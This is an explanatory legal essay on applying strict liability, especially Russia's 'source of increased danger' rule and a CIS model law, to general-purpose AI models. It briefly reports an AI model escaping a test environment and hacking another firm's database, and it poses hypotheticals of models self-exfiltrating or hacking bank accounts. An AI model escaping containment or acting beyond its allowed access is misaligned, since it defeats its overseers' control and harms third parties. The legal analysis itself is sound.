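# Liability for dangerous activities and general-purpose AI models

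## Liability without fault, and the chain from developer to victim

Under liability without fault, also called strict liability, a person must pay for harm they caused even if they took reasonable care to avoid it. It is part of tort law, which lets an injured person sue for compensation whether or not they had a contract with the defendant. The ordinary rule in tort law is fault liability, called negligence in common-law countries, under which the defendant pays only if they failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability applies to fewer kinds of cases, including blasting, storing explosives in populated areas and keeping wild animals.

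Lawyers and legislators now dispute whether artificial intelligence should join that list, especially general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into their own products. The most capable of these at any given time are called frontier models. In the United States, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to the companies developing them, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). In the European Union, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have eased a victim's burden of proof under fault rules, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation after recent incidents with AI agents. By late October 2026, EU lawmakers had split over whether to bring back AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s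 centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Law that predates AI has three kinds of rules for dangerous things: the "source of increased danger" of the post-Soviet civil codes, the French rule on things in a person's custody, and the common-law rule on abnormally dangerous activities. An accident with dynamite shows what they have in common.

### What a victim must prove

On 27 November 1962, two firms digging a tunnel for New York City set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a garage in Brooklyn. A wall cracked, a window broke and the cement floor heaved. The garage's owner, Spano, sued, and so did Davis, whose car was inside for repairs. The trial court awarded Spano about $4,400 and Davis $329, although neither had tried to show the blasters were careless.

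Under any of these liability rules, a victim has to prove causation and a kind of harm that the law compensates. American negligence law generally protects people against physical injury and property damage, but it covers purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a consumer defrauded by a negligently built AI sales agent, who may have no negligence claim under existing doctrine.

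Causation requires that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's act and that the link between them is not too remote. Courts often refuse damages for a consequence that nobody could have foreseen. The tunnel builders disputed causation, and their expert blamed the damage on poor maintenance and the building's age. In *Spano v. Perini Corp*, New York's highest court, in an opinion by Chief Judge Fuld (1969), removed the need to prove negligence but sent the case back for a ruling on causation, which the plaintiffs still had to prove. The New York Appellate Division (1969), in its own *Spano v. Perini Corp* decision, then found that the blasting had caused the damage and reinstated the awards.

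What separates the rules is the element that comes on top of harm and causation:

| Rule | Further element | In the garage case |
|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | Breach: the defendant failed to take reasonable care | The charge was too large for the distance, or the crew skipped a precaution |
| Product liability | Defect: the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect | The dynamite or its fuse was faulty, and Spano sues the maker |
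| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | None | The blast wrecked the garage |

Fault depends on how the defendant behaved, while a defect is a flaw in the product itself, so a careful manufacturer can still make a defective unit. In 1967 a Chrysler suddenly crossed a double line on a clear, dry day and hit an oncoming car head on. Judge Jones (1973), in *Codling v Paglia*, held that the maker of a defective product may be liable to an innocent bystander without proof of negligence. But product liability does not make the maker pay for all the harm its product causes. Dynamite that explodes as intended when a blaster fires it is not defective, even if the blast damages nearby garages.

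The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) keeps this structure. The claimant must prove damage, defect and the causal link, but a court will presume a defect if the defendant withholds relevant evidence or if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. It will also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the claimant and a defect is at least likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. The directive counts AI systems as products, including those available only through the cloud. According to the European Parliament, it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. American law is less settled because no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

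The garage case also raises the question of who pays when several parties are liable, because two firms ran the tunnel job. Under joint and several liability, each firm owes the victim the whole sum and may then claim shares from the others. Spano could collect the full $4,400 from either firm, and if one were bankrupt, the other would bear the shortfall. The European Parliament and Council set the same rule for firms liable for the same defective product, and a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what a firm owes the victim.

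### Why industry strained the fault rule

Fault liability works fairly well where accidents usually result from somebody's mistake. But explosives and heavy machinery caused accidents that damaged neighbouring property even when everyone had been careful. In one nineteenth-century New York case, Fuld recounts, a canal company's blasting threw earth and stones against a house and knocked down its stoop and part of its chimney. The company paid without any finding of carelessness. In another, a store of gunpowder blew up, and the court reasoned that if the greatest care could not prevent such an explosion, having taken care was no excuse.

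In 1893 New York's highest court ruled that a blaster who had not been negligent was liable only if debris physically struck the neighbour's property. It reasoned that the public gains when towns grow, and that liability would hinder people from improving their land. In 1969 Judge Fuld answered that the neighbour had never asked anyone to stop blasting. The only issue was "who should bear the cost of any resulting damage", and he placed that cost on the blaster because blasting remains risky however carefully people do it. His argument depends on the risk that remains after all reasonable care, so anyone applying it to AI has to show that a similar risk remains there.

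The other difficulty was proof, because a person hurt by a factory-made product rarely knows how the factory made it. Justice Traynor of California stressed this point in 1944 in a case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. Legislatures have drawn on both arguments. The European Parliament and Council call liability without fault the "sole means" of fairly dividing the risks of modern technological production, and they justify their rules on evidence by the manufacturer's better knowledge of its product. That wording is strong, given that their directive still requires victims to prove a defect.

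A legal system that imposes liability without fault must specify what liability attaches to. The common-law rule attaches it to an activity, so the tunnel builders are liable because they blasted. The post-Soviet codes attach it to a source of increased danger, an activity or object that people cannot fully control, and make its holder liable, meaning the person who lawfully possesses it. French law makes the custodian liable, meaning the person who has the use, direction and control of the thing. The choice hardly matters with dynamite, because the firm that sets off the charge carries on the activity, possesses the explosive and controls it, but with an AI model the actor, the holder and the custodian can be three different firms.

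### How a model reaches the world

A model is a mathematical function with a vast number of numerical values, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Ramakrishnan traces its path from the laboratory outwards. Training begins with weights set more or less at random. An algorithm then repeatedly feeds the model text, compares its guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly. The resulting model can predict text and do little else. Nobody chose the individual weights or can tell simply by reading them how the model will behave. At this stage the model has no outside users, and the developer, the company that trains and releases it, can learn what it does only by testing it.

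The developer next fine-tunes the model, training it further to make it useful and, within limits, safe. The developer shows it examples of good answers, rewards the responses that people prefer, and has it attempt problems with checkable solutions, reinforcing the reasoning that led to correct results. Extra software can then give the model standing instructions and tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. During fine-tuning, the developer can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests before anyone makes one. But the developer does not fully know what the model can do, because a small amount of later fine-tuning can sharply improve its performance, and the best ways to draw out its abilities may be discovered only after release.

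Most frontier developers release their models as a hosted service. Users reach the model through a website, and other firms connect their software to it through a programming interface, while the weights stay on computers the developer controls. The developer can scan requests for suspicious patterns, check a customer's age or identity, correct the model's behaviour and cut off an account. It can also let customers fine-tune their own copies and still withdraw access to them. These defences are imperfect. The UK AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, though the best-protected models took longer and more sophisticated attacks to break. Even so, the developer of a hosted model can sometimes detect and stop a harmful use.

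Posting the weights online for anyone to download, which developers call open-weight or open-source release, permanently ends that control. A person with modest technical skill can train the safeguards away and run the modified model on other machines. The developer cannot see this happen, and cannot repair copies already in circulation if it discovers a flaw. Any remaining power to supervise a copy belongs to whoever runs it. Openness also has safety benefits, since outside researchers can study a model's inner workings only if they have its weights, and it may reduce a few large companies' control over the technology.

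Some releases fall in between. Anthropic gave one powerful model to selected parties, including organisations that look after critical infrastructure, before offering it more widely. An outsider or a disloyal employee can also steal a model's weights. The consequences are roughly those of an open release, except that the developer may not know about the theft.

Developers also use their strongest models internally, mainly for AI research. The developer is then the only user, so only it can monitor the model and shut it down, and outsiders depend heavily on what it discloses. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked into another company's online database. Nobody had sold or released the model, which is why the European debate Jahangir describes extends to harm during testing.

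Deployers, further along the chain, are firms that offer products built on someone else's model. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that takes a copy of a model's weights and fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases. The university knows its patients and can check the diagnoses against their records, but the developer sees none of this. If the university fine-tunes the model carelessly and a patient receives a wrong diagnosis, the university is the party that could have caught the error. The user, at the end of the chain, decides what to ask and what to do with the answer, and may be the only person who knows what the answer is for.

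### What sets a model apart from a factory or a car

Stanciuc quotes a Green member of the European Parliament who said during the European debate, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison fits a model that plainly malfunctions. It fits other cases less well, because a charger has one use and its maker can list most of the ways it might hurt someone. The same is true of a car, and of an AI model trained only to drive one. A general-purpose model may write software and discuss medical symptoms for customers the developer has never met, so the developer has far more possible misuses to foresee and far more trouble insuring against them.

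Often the harm also depends on another person's decision. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice can break into a digital wallet and empty it. The lessons may be the same ones an honest student would get, so a developer who read every word might find no reason to stop them, even though the theft would not have happened without the model.

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, set out three cases that differ in how many hands the harm passes through. In one, a computer worm that a model wrote during the developer's own tests escapes and damages millions of machines; nobody stands between developer and victim, much as in the Brooklyn blast. In another, a user innocently tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. In the last, a criminal uses a poorly protected model to build the worm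 on purpose. They think the developer plausibly liable in all three if it was careless. If it was careful, fault liability gives the victims nothing from the developer, and everything depends on whether a stricter rule reaches it and how far down the chain that rule runs.

In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, Kim (2023) argues against blaming the machine when many people are involved, because human control over AI has been dispersed among them and has not disappeared. Parts of Kim's technical case are dated, such as the remark that language models only generate likely sequences of words. The model that broke out of OpenAI's test environment did more than that. The legal point still holds, since people trained that model, built the environment and decided what it could reach. Dispersed control still makes things hard for victims, who must trace causation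 even under strict liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that someone whose bank password a criminal has stolen may never find out that an AI model played any part.

It is unclear whether a rule built around a blast, a possessed object or a thing under someone's control can identify the right defendant in the chain from developer to victim, and for which harms. Strict liability would also make developers pay for accidents that happen despite reasonable care, which fault liability does not. The added cost might lead developers to test more and build better safeguards, or it might mostly discourage them from releasing products that people would have found useful.

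## The case for treating AI as a "source of increased danger"

Russian courts could apply strict liability to an AI model without new legislation, because the general rule on dangerous activities has an open-ended list. Article 1079 of the Civil Code covers anyone whose activity exposes people nearby to increased danger. Its examples are transport vehicles, machinery, high-voltage electricity, atomic energy, explosives, strong poisons and construction work, followed by "etc." Bidyanova (2023) treats the list as illustrative, so a court would have to decide whether AI is similar enough to the listed examples.

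### How Article 1079 works

Suppose a building firm leases a crane and operates it with its own crew. A cable snaps and a beam falls on a passer-by. The passer-by has to prove the injury and show that the crane caused it. The firm must then pay, even if it inspected the cable that morning, unless it proves that the victim intended the injury or that the cause was force majeure, an extraordinary event it could not have prevented.

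Liability falls on the holder, so the building firm pays rather than the leasing company. A holder may possess the source as its owner, under a lease, under a power of attorney to drive a vehicle, or on any other lawful ground. The English translation in *Civil Code of the Russian Federation Part Two* uses "owner" for "holder", which is misleading because a lessee also qualifies.

If thieves drive the crane away and injure someone, they are liable instead of the firm, provided the firm proves that it lost possession through their unlawful acts. But if the firm was also at fault for the loss, perhaps by leaving the site unlocked, a court may hold it liable along with the thieves. If the crane swings into a passing bus, injuring a pedestrian, the holders of the crane and the bus are each liable to the pedestrian for the full damages. Liability between the holders for damage to the crane and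 the bus follows the ordinary fault rule.

Neighbouring articles determine how much the victim receives and from whom. Article 1080 makes everyone who jointly causes harm jointly and severally liable, and a court may divide the debt among them only if the victim asks and it serves the victim's interests. Whoever pays can recover from the others according to their degree of fault, or in equal shares if the degree of fault cannot be determined. Under Article 1083, a court reduces the award if the victim's gross negligence contributed to the harm. When the holder was not at fault in such a case, the court may refuse compensation altogether, though never for death or bodily injury. Article 1100 adds compensation for moral harm (physical and mental suffering), and the victim need not prove fault when a source of increased danger has harmed someone's life or health.

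This rule differs less from ordinary liability in Russia than in the United States. *Artificial Intelligence Systems and Non-Contractual Civil Liability* (Izhaev and Kuteynikov, 2024) explains that under Article 1064, a person who causes harm must pay unless they prove that they were not at fault. Someone injured by an AI system therefore does not have to prove the developer's fault, and strict liability helps them only where the developer can show that it was not at fault. Strict liability may still matter a good deal for frontier models, because their developers test them heavily and could use the records as evidence in court.

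Product liability covers some of the same harms. Under Article 1095, a seller or manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product regardless of fault, but only if someone acquired the product for consumption and not for business. Selivanova and Sarkisian (2025) point out in *Legal Models of Liability for Harm Caused by AI Systems* that developers build most AI systems for commercial or other non-personal uses. A patient hurt by diagnostic software that a hospital bought would have trouble using Article 1095 against the software's maker, so it matters more whether Article 1079 applies.

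### Is the source an activity or an object?

The phrase "source of increased danger" comes from Soviet Russia's first civil code, of 1922. Article 404 covered people and enterprises whose activity carried increased danger, such as railways, tramways, factories, dealers in flammable materials and keepers of wild animals. They were liable for harm the activity caused unless they proved force majeure or the victim's intent or gross negligence. Under the present code, gross negligence alone no longer defeats a claim for bodily injury. Max-EuP's *Russian Civil Code*, an encyclopaedia entry, describes an astonishing continuity in Russian private law across the revolution of 1917 and the Soviet collapse of 1991, and this rule's history fits that description.

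Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the "source" is an activity, such as running a railway, or an object, such as a locomotive. The wording of Article 1079 supports both views. The article opens with people whose activity is dangerous, but its later provisions concern something that a person can lease, hand over or lose to a thief, which fits an object better than an activity. Some writers combine the two views and define the source as an object that people cannot fully control while using it.

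The Russian Supreme Court defines a source of increased danger as any activity that creates a greater likelihood of harm because people cannot fully control it. The definition also covers objects and substances with the same properties through their use, transport and storage. It is in paragraph 18 of Plenum ruling No. 1 of 26 January 2010, which instructs lower courts on cases of death and bodily injury. According to *Особенности гражданско-правовой ответственности владельца источника…* (2022), the Russian court took it from a 1986 definition by the USSR Supreme Court.

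If the source of increased danger is an activity, a court looks at what the defendant was doing with the AI model. Using it to draft party invitations would hardly count, but letting it operate the valves of a chemical plant might, even if the model is the same. If the source is an object, the court has to decide whether the model itself is dangerous, and that decision applies to every use. This approach suits a poison, which is dangerous whoever holds it, better than a general-purpose model. But under the object theory, a developer can know before release whether its model counts as a source of increased danger, while under the activity theory it may have to wait to see how customers use the model.

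*On the Concept and Attributes of a Source of Increased Danger* (2026) accepts both kinds of source but defines them by a raised potential for harm and by outcomes that people cannot predict well enough, rather than by a lack of human control. This change would matter for hosted models. A developer can shut down a hosted model within moments and might tell a court that the model is under its control, but it still cannot reliably predict what the model will do with an unfamiliar request. Unpredictability therefore describes the danger more accurately than lack of control does, although courts follow the 2010 ruling, which is framed in terms of control.

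### Sukhanov's argument

Evgeny Sukhanov, a civil lawyer at Moscow State University, applied the 2010 test to AI in June 2026 while criticizing a government bill in *A Draft Law on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Law Issues of Digitalization* (Sukhanov, 2026). He first rules out the AI system itself as a defendant. A company can be a legal person, he argues, because its founders set aside assets from which creditors can collect, but an AI system owns nothing, so a judgment against it would be worthless. He suspects that proposals to give AI legal personality reflect developers' and operators' wish to shift their own liability for its unpredictable results onto the system.

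If AI is not a person, it must be an object of law, and Sukhanov classes it as a kind of computer program. He says its use undoubtedly creates a greater likelihood of harm because people cannot fully control it. This is the Supreme Court's test for a source of increased danger. The lawful holder must therefore pay for the harm AI causes, including accidental harm. Sukhanov counts operators and owners of AI services as holders, as well as model developers "under certain conditions", which he does not specify.

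Sukhanov gives little evidence for moving from "object" to "source of increased danger", the step that needs it. He notes that, under the bill, people were to take account of the likelihood of harm to life, health, reputation and property. That shows its drafters thought AI could hurt people, but so can ordinary objects such as ladders. His practical example is a footnote about a Pentagon lawsuit over an unsuccessful use of Claude, Anthropic's model. But the dispute involved no accident and began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

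The evidence is stronger for the part of the test about control, because a model's weights reveal little about its behaviour and its safeguards are imperfect. The part about likelihood is harder to establish, because nearly all requests to a model end harmlessly. That alone doesn't exclude models, since nearly all car journeys also end harmlessly and vehicles are the first example in Article 1079. A court would need some idea of how much more harm models cause than earlier ways of doing the same tasks, and Sukhanov doesn't make that comparison.

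Sukhanov is more persuasive on the bill's defects. Under Article 11 of the bill, liability was supposed to follow existing law, but developers, operators and service owners would have been liable only if they knew, or should have known, that the harmful result was possible. They would have avoided liability by taking exhaustive precautions and obeying the law. The bill also divided liability in proportion to each party's fault, while Article 1080 of the Civil Code lets the victim collect full damages from any one of them. If the deployer were bankrupt and the developer solvent, the victim would have lost the deployer's share under the bill but recovered it from the developer under the Code. Sukhanov overstates his case when he claims that all modern legal systems make holders of dangerous sources liable without fault. Common-law countries generally make drivers pay only for negligence, though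 his point about Russian law does not depend on the broader claim.

Sukhanov adds that automation has not changed older duties. A haulage company that replaces its drivers with software is still responsible for the cargo, and businesses are still liable under the Code for accidental breaches of contract. This argument supports holding a deployer liable, because the deployer chose to automate and has a relationship with the customer. It is weaker support for claims by strangers against a developer two contracts away.

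On 23 April 2026, the presidential council on civil legislation declined to support the bill. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, adopted an amended framework version in July. The president signed a law on large AI models that month, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). By then the drafters had left liability to later acts, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026), so the debate over liability is still about Article 1079.

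### Scholars who would include only some systems

Izhaev and Kuteynikov list several Russian writers who argued before Sukhanov that AI systems are sources of increased danger and that their holders should be liable. Izhaev and Kuteynikov object that AI ranges from robot vacuum cleaners to autonomous military drones, and that most simple systems cannot seriously harm anyone. They accept that driverless vehicles, drones and surgical robots may qualify, and they read the 2010 definition as letting the judge decide each case.

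Their larger complaint is that the holder, the person who owns an AI system, is often just its user and has much less influence on its safety than the developer. Making the holder pay therefore does little to make the system safer, and it may frighten buyers away, which would hold back the industry. They would make developers strictly liable for high-risk systems and apply fault liability to the rest.

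This complaint is strong when the holder is someone who bought a robot in a shop. It mostly does not apply to a hosted frontier model, because the developer is plausibly the holder. Making the holder pay would then put the cost on the party that Izhaev and Kuteynikov want to hold liable.

They are less convincing on general-purpose models, which they class as low-risk by default and as high-risk once someone fine-tunes them for a dangerous product. They defend fault liability for low-risk systems by arguing that these systems will be technically simple and not very autonomous, so a victim can find out who did what. But frontier models are complex and autonomous even without such fine-tuning. When one broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026, nobody had fine-tuned it for a dangerous product.

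Selivanova and Sarkisian start from a position closer to Sukhanov's. They see human inability to control an activity as the central feature of Article 1079, and they support treating the use of AI as a source of increased danger. They then narrow the claim according to whether a system causes harm directly. In their view, robots, drones and driverless cars can injure people directly and so belong close to the activities Article 1079 covers. Systems that recommend, diagnose or generate text cause harm only indirectly, so the developer or operator should pay unless it proves it was not at fault.

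This distinction made more sense when generative systems only produced text for people to read. Agents built on general-purpose models now send payments, run code and change records without a person approving each step. If such an agent empties a stranger's bank account, it causes the loss without human intervention, even though no robot is involved. A test based on whether a person had a real chance to stop the harm would preserve the purpose of the distinction without tying it to hardware.

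Selivanova and Sarkisian respond well to a force majeure defence that developers might try when a model hallucinates, or gives plausible but false answers. They treat hallucinations as an ordinary business risk when people can detect them and predict their frequency. Only an error outside the tolerated range could raise the question of force majeure. Kazantsev, of Russia's Chamber of Commerce and Industry, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI to cars. Most motorists have only a vague idea of how their cars work, but they are still liable for accidents.

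Kazantsev (2025), in *Правовые механизмы распределения ответственности за вред, причиненный системами искусственного интеллекта*, agrees that AI seems intuitively to meet the 2010 definition, but denies that every system does. He proposes a grid of seven risk categories and seven possible defendants. The court would look for fault among the defendants in an order that depends on the risk category, and would impose liability without fault only if it could not establish fault. He worries that nobody would buy AI systems if owners always paid, and that few people would build them if developers always paid.

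The proposals lead to different defendants for the same model:

| Proposal | General-purpose model in ordinary use | Same model in a high-risk product |
|---|---|---|
| Sukhanov | Strict liability for operators and service owners, sometimes the developer | The same |
| Izhaev and Kuteynikov | Fault liability | Strict liability for the base model's developer or the firm that fine-tuned it, depending on the facts |
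| Selivanova and Sarkisian | Presumed fault; the provider answers for defects in the base model, the operator for poor adaptation or use | Strict liability for the holder if the product is an autonomous machine; otherwise operator and developer answer together or one after the other |
| Kazantsev | Search for fault from the owner to the user and then the developer | For danger to life and health, search from the customer who commissioned the system to the developer and then the owner |

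Kazantsev's grid would remove much of what makes Article 1079 useful to a victim. Under the article, the passer-by under the crane needs to identify one holder and prove the accident. Under the grid, the same person might wait while the court examines the conduct of an owner, a user, a developer and even a regulator before anyone becomes liable without fault. The grid may divide the cost more fairly among the firms, but the Code already lets them do that among themselves after one of them has paid.

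### Software as a dangerous thing

A court that wants to apply Article 1079 to a model has to deal with the physical character of the rule. Bidyanova recounts that the Soviet jurist Krasavchikov linked sources of increased danger to forms of energy and sorted them into physical, chemical, physico-chemical and biological groups. Model weights fit none of these groups because they are stored numbers, and any energy that hurts someone comes from a machine the software runs or from a person who acts on its output.

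The 2010 definition weakens this objection because its test is likelihood and control, and it does not mention energy. The statutory list also includes construction work, which is not a single physical force. The activity theory easily covers software, since operating a power station with an AI system is a human activity. Under the object theory, a court would have to extend the rule from physical things to information, and then explain why the rule excludes chemistry textbooks, which can also help someone make a poison. The best reason is probably that an AI agent, unlike a textbook, can carry out the steps it describes. That argument applies better to models connected to tools than to models that only answer questions.

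The kind of harm also matters. The Supreme Court wrote its 2010 ruling for cases of death and bodily injury, but Article 1079 also covers property damage, such as when an AI system wrecks a machine. When a claim rests on a source of increased danger, however, a person can get compensation for moral harm without proving fault only if their life or health was harmed. Someone whose savings an AI agent lost could not get it on that basis. Article 1100 separately allows compensation for moral harm without proof of fault when false statements damage someone's reputation, so a person defamed by a chatbot would not need to show that the chatbot was a source of increased danger.

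### One model, many holders

A court can usually work out who held a crane because a crane can be in only one place, but a model's developer can keep one copy and let a million other people download it. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights and the customer gets only access. This resembles hiring a crane together with its owner's crew, and on the object theory the developer is the natural holder.

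Under the activity theory, the deployer may also be liable. A firm that sells automated medical advice carries on that activity itself, even if the model runs on another company's computers. This matches Sukhanov's list, which puts operators and service owners ahead of developers. A victim could then try to hold both firms jointly liable under Article 1080, though a court would first have to find that they had caused the harm together.

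Whoever runs a downloaded copy of a model is the holder of that copy. The developer still has its own copy, but that copy did not hurt anyone. Read strictly, Article 1079 therefore puts a heavier burden on a developer that keeps control of its model than on one that posts the weights online. This is an awkward result for a rule about danger that people cannot control. It follows from the rule's focus on possession, which works for cranes because the first holder no longer has the crane after handing it over.

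A developer that publishes a model's weights might still be held liable, but each way of doing so has a problem. *Субъекты гражданско-правовой ответственности за вред, причиненный в результате применения технологий искусственного интеллекта* (Erahtina, Popanu and colleagues, 2022) concludes that the people liable are primarily the copyright holders, because copyright protects AI software. A developer usually keeps its copyright when it publishes weights under an open licence, so this approach would cover it. But copyright is a right to license copying and use, and it gives the developer no practical control over a copy on someone else's server. A court might instead treat the release of the weights as the dangerous activity. It would then have to explain why selling a car is not one, since Article 1079 of the Code makes the driver strictly liable and leaves the manufacturer's liability to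 the rules on defects.

Sukhanov's conditions for developer liability could solve this problem, but they are unspecified. One workable condition would be that the developer either still controls the copy that caused the harm or released it knowing of a danger that later users could not remove. The second alternative reintroduces fault, however, because it depends on what the developer knew.

### Stolen weights

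The Code's defence for theft assumes that the thief deprives the holder of the thing, but someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. If the model and its copies are a single source of increased danger, the developer never lost possession and cannot use the defence, so it could be strictly liable for harm the thief causes. If every copy is a separate source, the developer never possessed the thief's copy, and Article 1079 does not apply to the developer, even if it protected the weights carelessly.

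Neither result is attractive, and a court would probably treat the copying as an unlawful taking. The thief would then be liable, and the developer would share that liability only if it was at fault for the loss. So although the rule is strict, the developer's liability for stolen weights would depend on whether it took enough care in guarding the model. The victim's recovery is likely to depend on this too, since someone who steals a frontier model is unlikely to stay within reach of a Russian court.

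When a criminal misuses a hosted model, the weights stay with the developer and nothing has been taken, so the only complete defences left are force majeure and the victim's own intent. The developer would have to argue that the criminal, not the model, caused the harm.

If a model copied itself out of the developer's systems without help from anyone outside the company, the developer could not rely on the rule on theft. That defence requires unlawful acts by "other persons", and on Sukhanov's argument an AI system is an object, not a person. The developer would therefore be liable for the escaped copy, much as the keeper of an escaped tiger would have been under the code of 1922.

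## What Russia, Kazakhstan, Vietnam and the CIS have enacted or proposed

A court applying Article 1079 to an AI model would have to decide for itself whether the model is a source of increased danger and who holds it. A legislature could settle both questions in one sentence, but the closest text so far has no legal force.

### The CIS model law

The Interparliamentary Assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), an association of former Soviet republics, drafts model laws for the member states. On 18 April 2025 it adopted a model law on AI technologies, No. 58-8. The model law is not binding, so national parliaments may copy, alter or ignore it. Victims cannot rely on it in court until a national parliament enacts it.

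Article 15 imposes strict liability for harm caused by AI technologies classed as high-risk. Owners, developers and operators are jointly liable, including when the harm comes from several AI technologies interacting. Article 36 provides for compulsory liability insurance for high-risk AI activities.

Suppose a member state enacted these articles, and a hospital there owned a high-risk system that set drug doses. A contractor ran the system, and another firm had trained it. A patient who received an overdose would have to prove her injury and that the system caused it. She could then claim full damages from any of the three, without finding out whether the training, the maintenance or the hospital's settings caused the overdose.

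Bogustov, who teaches law in Grodno, Belarus, argues in *Trends in the Development of Tort Law…* (2026) that Article 15 in effect treats high-risk AI as a source of increased danger. Bogustov reasons that civil law already imposes liability without fault for such sources, so extending it to high-risk AI puts the two in the same class. This inference is loose, because the maker of a defective kettle is also liable without fault, though a kettle is not considered a source of increased danger.

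Bogustov's argument about control is better. The model law defines AI to include systems that find solutions without an algorithm set in advance, and he points out that the owner, developer or operator of such a system may be unable to control it fully. Lack of full control is one part of the Russian Supreme Court's two-part test. The restriction to high-risk systems presumably covers the other part, a greater likelihood of harm.

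Even if Bogustov is right about the classification, the two rules make different parties liable. Article 1079 makes the holder liable, so a developer that has posted its weights online could argue that somebody else held the copy that did the damage. That argument would fail under Article 15, which covers the developer as well as the owner and operator. The drawback is that a developer could be strictly liable for a high-risk product that strangers built from its weights without telling it.

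That result depends on who counts as the developer of a high-risk system. The hospital's dosing system is clearly high-risk, but the general-purpose model it runs on may also draft letters and translate menus. If "developer" means only the firm that built the dosing system, Article 15 does not apply to the frontier developer. Bogustov does not discuss general-purpose models, so a parliament that copied the article would need to decide whether "developer" includes the frontier developer.

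Bogustov also describes Article 15 as "channelling" liability, a word lawyers more often use for a rule that makes one named party solely liable, as many countries do with the operator of a nuclear power station. Article 15 makes each of three possible defendants liable to the victim for the full amount. This is generous to victims, but three firms may each have to buy insurance against the same loss. Bogustov supports compulsory insurance, citing the French jurist René Savatier's argument that it is necessary to ensure victims can always find a defendant able to pay.

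The Assembly reached this position fairly quickly. In its April 2023 recommendations, it had only noted a need to look for new models of liability, including unconditional liability, and acknowledged that the liable person can be hard to identify when developers, operators and data owners all contribute to a system. Some scholars Bogustov cites want to go further and create special measures for AI itself. He replies that strict liability, joint liability and compulsory insurance are familiar tools that can be adapted. His argument is convincing on who pays, but these tools do less for a victim who cannot show that an AI system was involved.

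### Russia's draft of March 2026

A broad Russian bill on AI regulation, published in draft on 18 March 2026, aimed to make each participant responsible for the stage it could influence. According to the law firm BGP Litigation (2026), in *Закон об ИИ в России*, developers, operators and service owners would have been liable for harm from defects they could have discovered with reasonable prudence, unless they had taken measures to prevent the harm. Users would have been liable for unlawful use of an output if they had obtained it deliberately or had broken the service's terms.

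Operators and users also had four defences: force majeure, the victim's intent, hidden defects in the AI, and unlawful acts by third parties that they could not have prevented. The hidden-defect defence leaves a large gap. A model could pass every reasonable test and then give a clinic's patient a harmful recommendation because of a flaw nobody could have found. The developer would not be liable, because reasonable prudence would not have revealed the flaw. The operator would not be liable, because the defect was hidden, and neither would a doctor who followed the terms of use. The patient would bear the whole loss. Article 1079 is most useful in this kind of accident.

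Sukhanov objected to the fault standard and proportionate shares in Article 11 of the draft, and also found the article internally inconsistent. It first provided that liability would follow existing legislation, which includes the Civil Code, but then set out rules that depart from the Code, so a court hearing an injured person's claim would not have known which part to apply.

Sukhanov's objection about proof deserves more space than he gives it. Article 11 of the draft required someone to establish through "investigative actions", a term from criminal procedure that he quotes with some disdain, that the developer, operator or service owner knew or should have known that the harmful result was possible. In an ordinary Russian tort case, the defendant has to disprove fault. If the draft meant that the claimant had to prove what a developer knew, it would have left victims worse off than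 they were without an AI law.

The draft had one advantage over the Code, a list of concrete safety duties. Developers would have had to model the risks of the intended use and document the model's limitations. Operators would have had to test whether a system could serve unlawful purposes, record incidents, and suspend the system at once if it threatened life or health. A judge deciding whether a firm had been careless could have started from that list, whereas the Code contains nothing specific about what care in developing AI involves.

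Under the draft, an operator that had compensated a victim could also recover from the developer by proving that the defect was the developer's fault. This would be difficult for a firm that only rents access to a model and has never seen its training records. BGP Litigation expects that tracing harm along the chain of firms would require a new technical method and specialised experts, and notes that Russia has no case law on such disputes.

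The presidential council on civil legislation declined to support the draft in April and added that it could not replace or change the existing system of private law.

### The law that Russia passed

The bill that the State Duma passed on 8 July 2026 grew out of the March draft, but it was much shorter, with 13 articles, and had a different title and purpose: state support for large Russian models. Denuo reports that the drafters removed the liability provisions after the council's criticism. The president signed the bill, and it was published on 26 July as Federal Law No. 243-FZ, the number given in aebrus.ru's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). The first provisions took effect on 1 September, according to ПРАЙМ's *В России с 1 сентября вступили в силу положения о регулировании ИИ* (2026), and others follow on 1 March 2027.

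Russia's law covers "large foundation models", which it defines as programs with at least one billion parameters that can do many tasks and serve as a basis for other software. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) gives YandexGPT, GigaChat, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as examples. Although the law is devoted to general-purpose models, it has no rule on who pays when one of them harms someone, so the Civil Code still decides.

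The law imposes some safety duties, but only on developers of models officially designated "sovereign" or "national". Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) lists these duties, which apply from March 2027, as security measures, operating rules, and technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the model is safe to use. A person injured by a national model could cite a breach of these duties as evidence of carelessness, but a person injured by a foreign model that behaved identically could not. This difference would not matter if a court treated both models as sources of increased danger, because the holder would be liable whether or not it had been careless.

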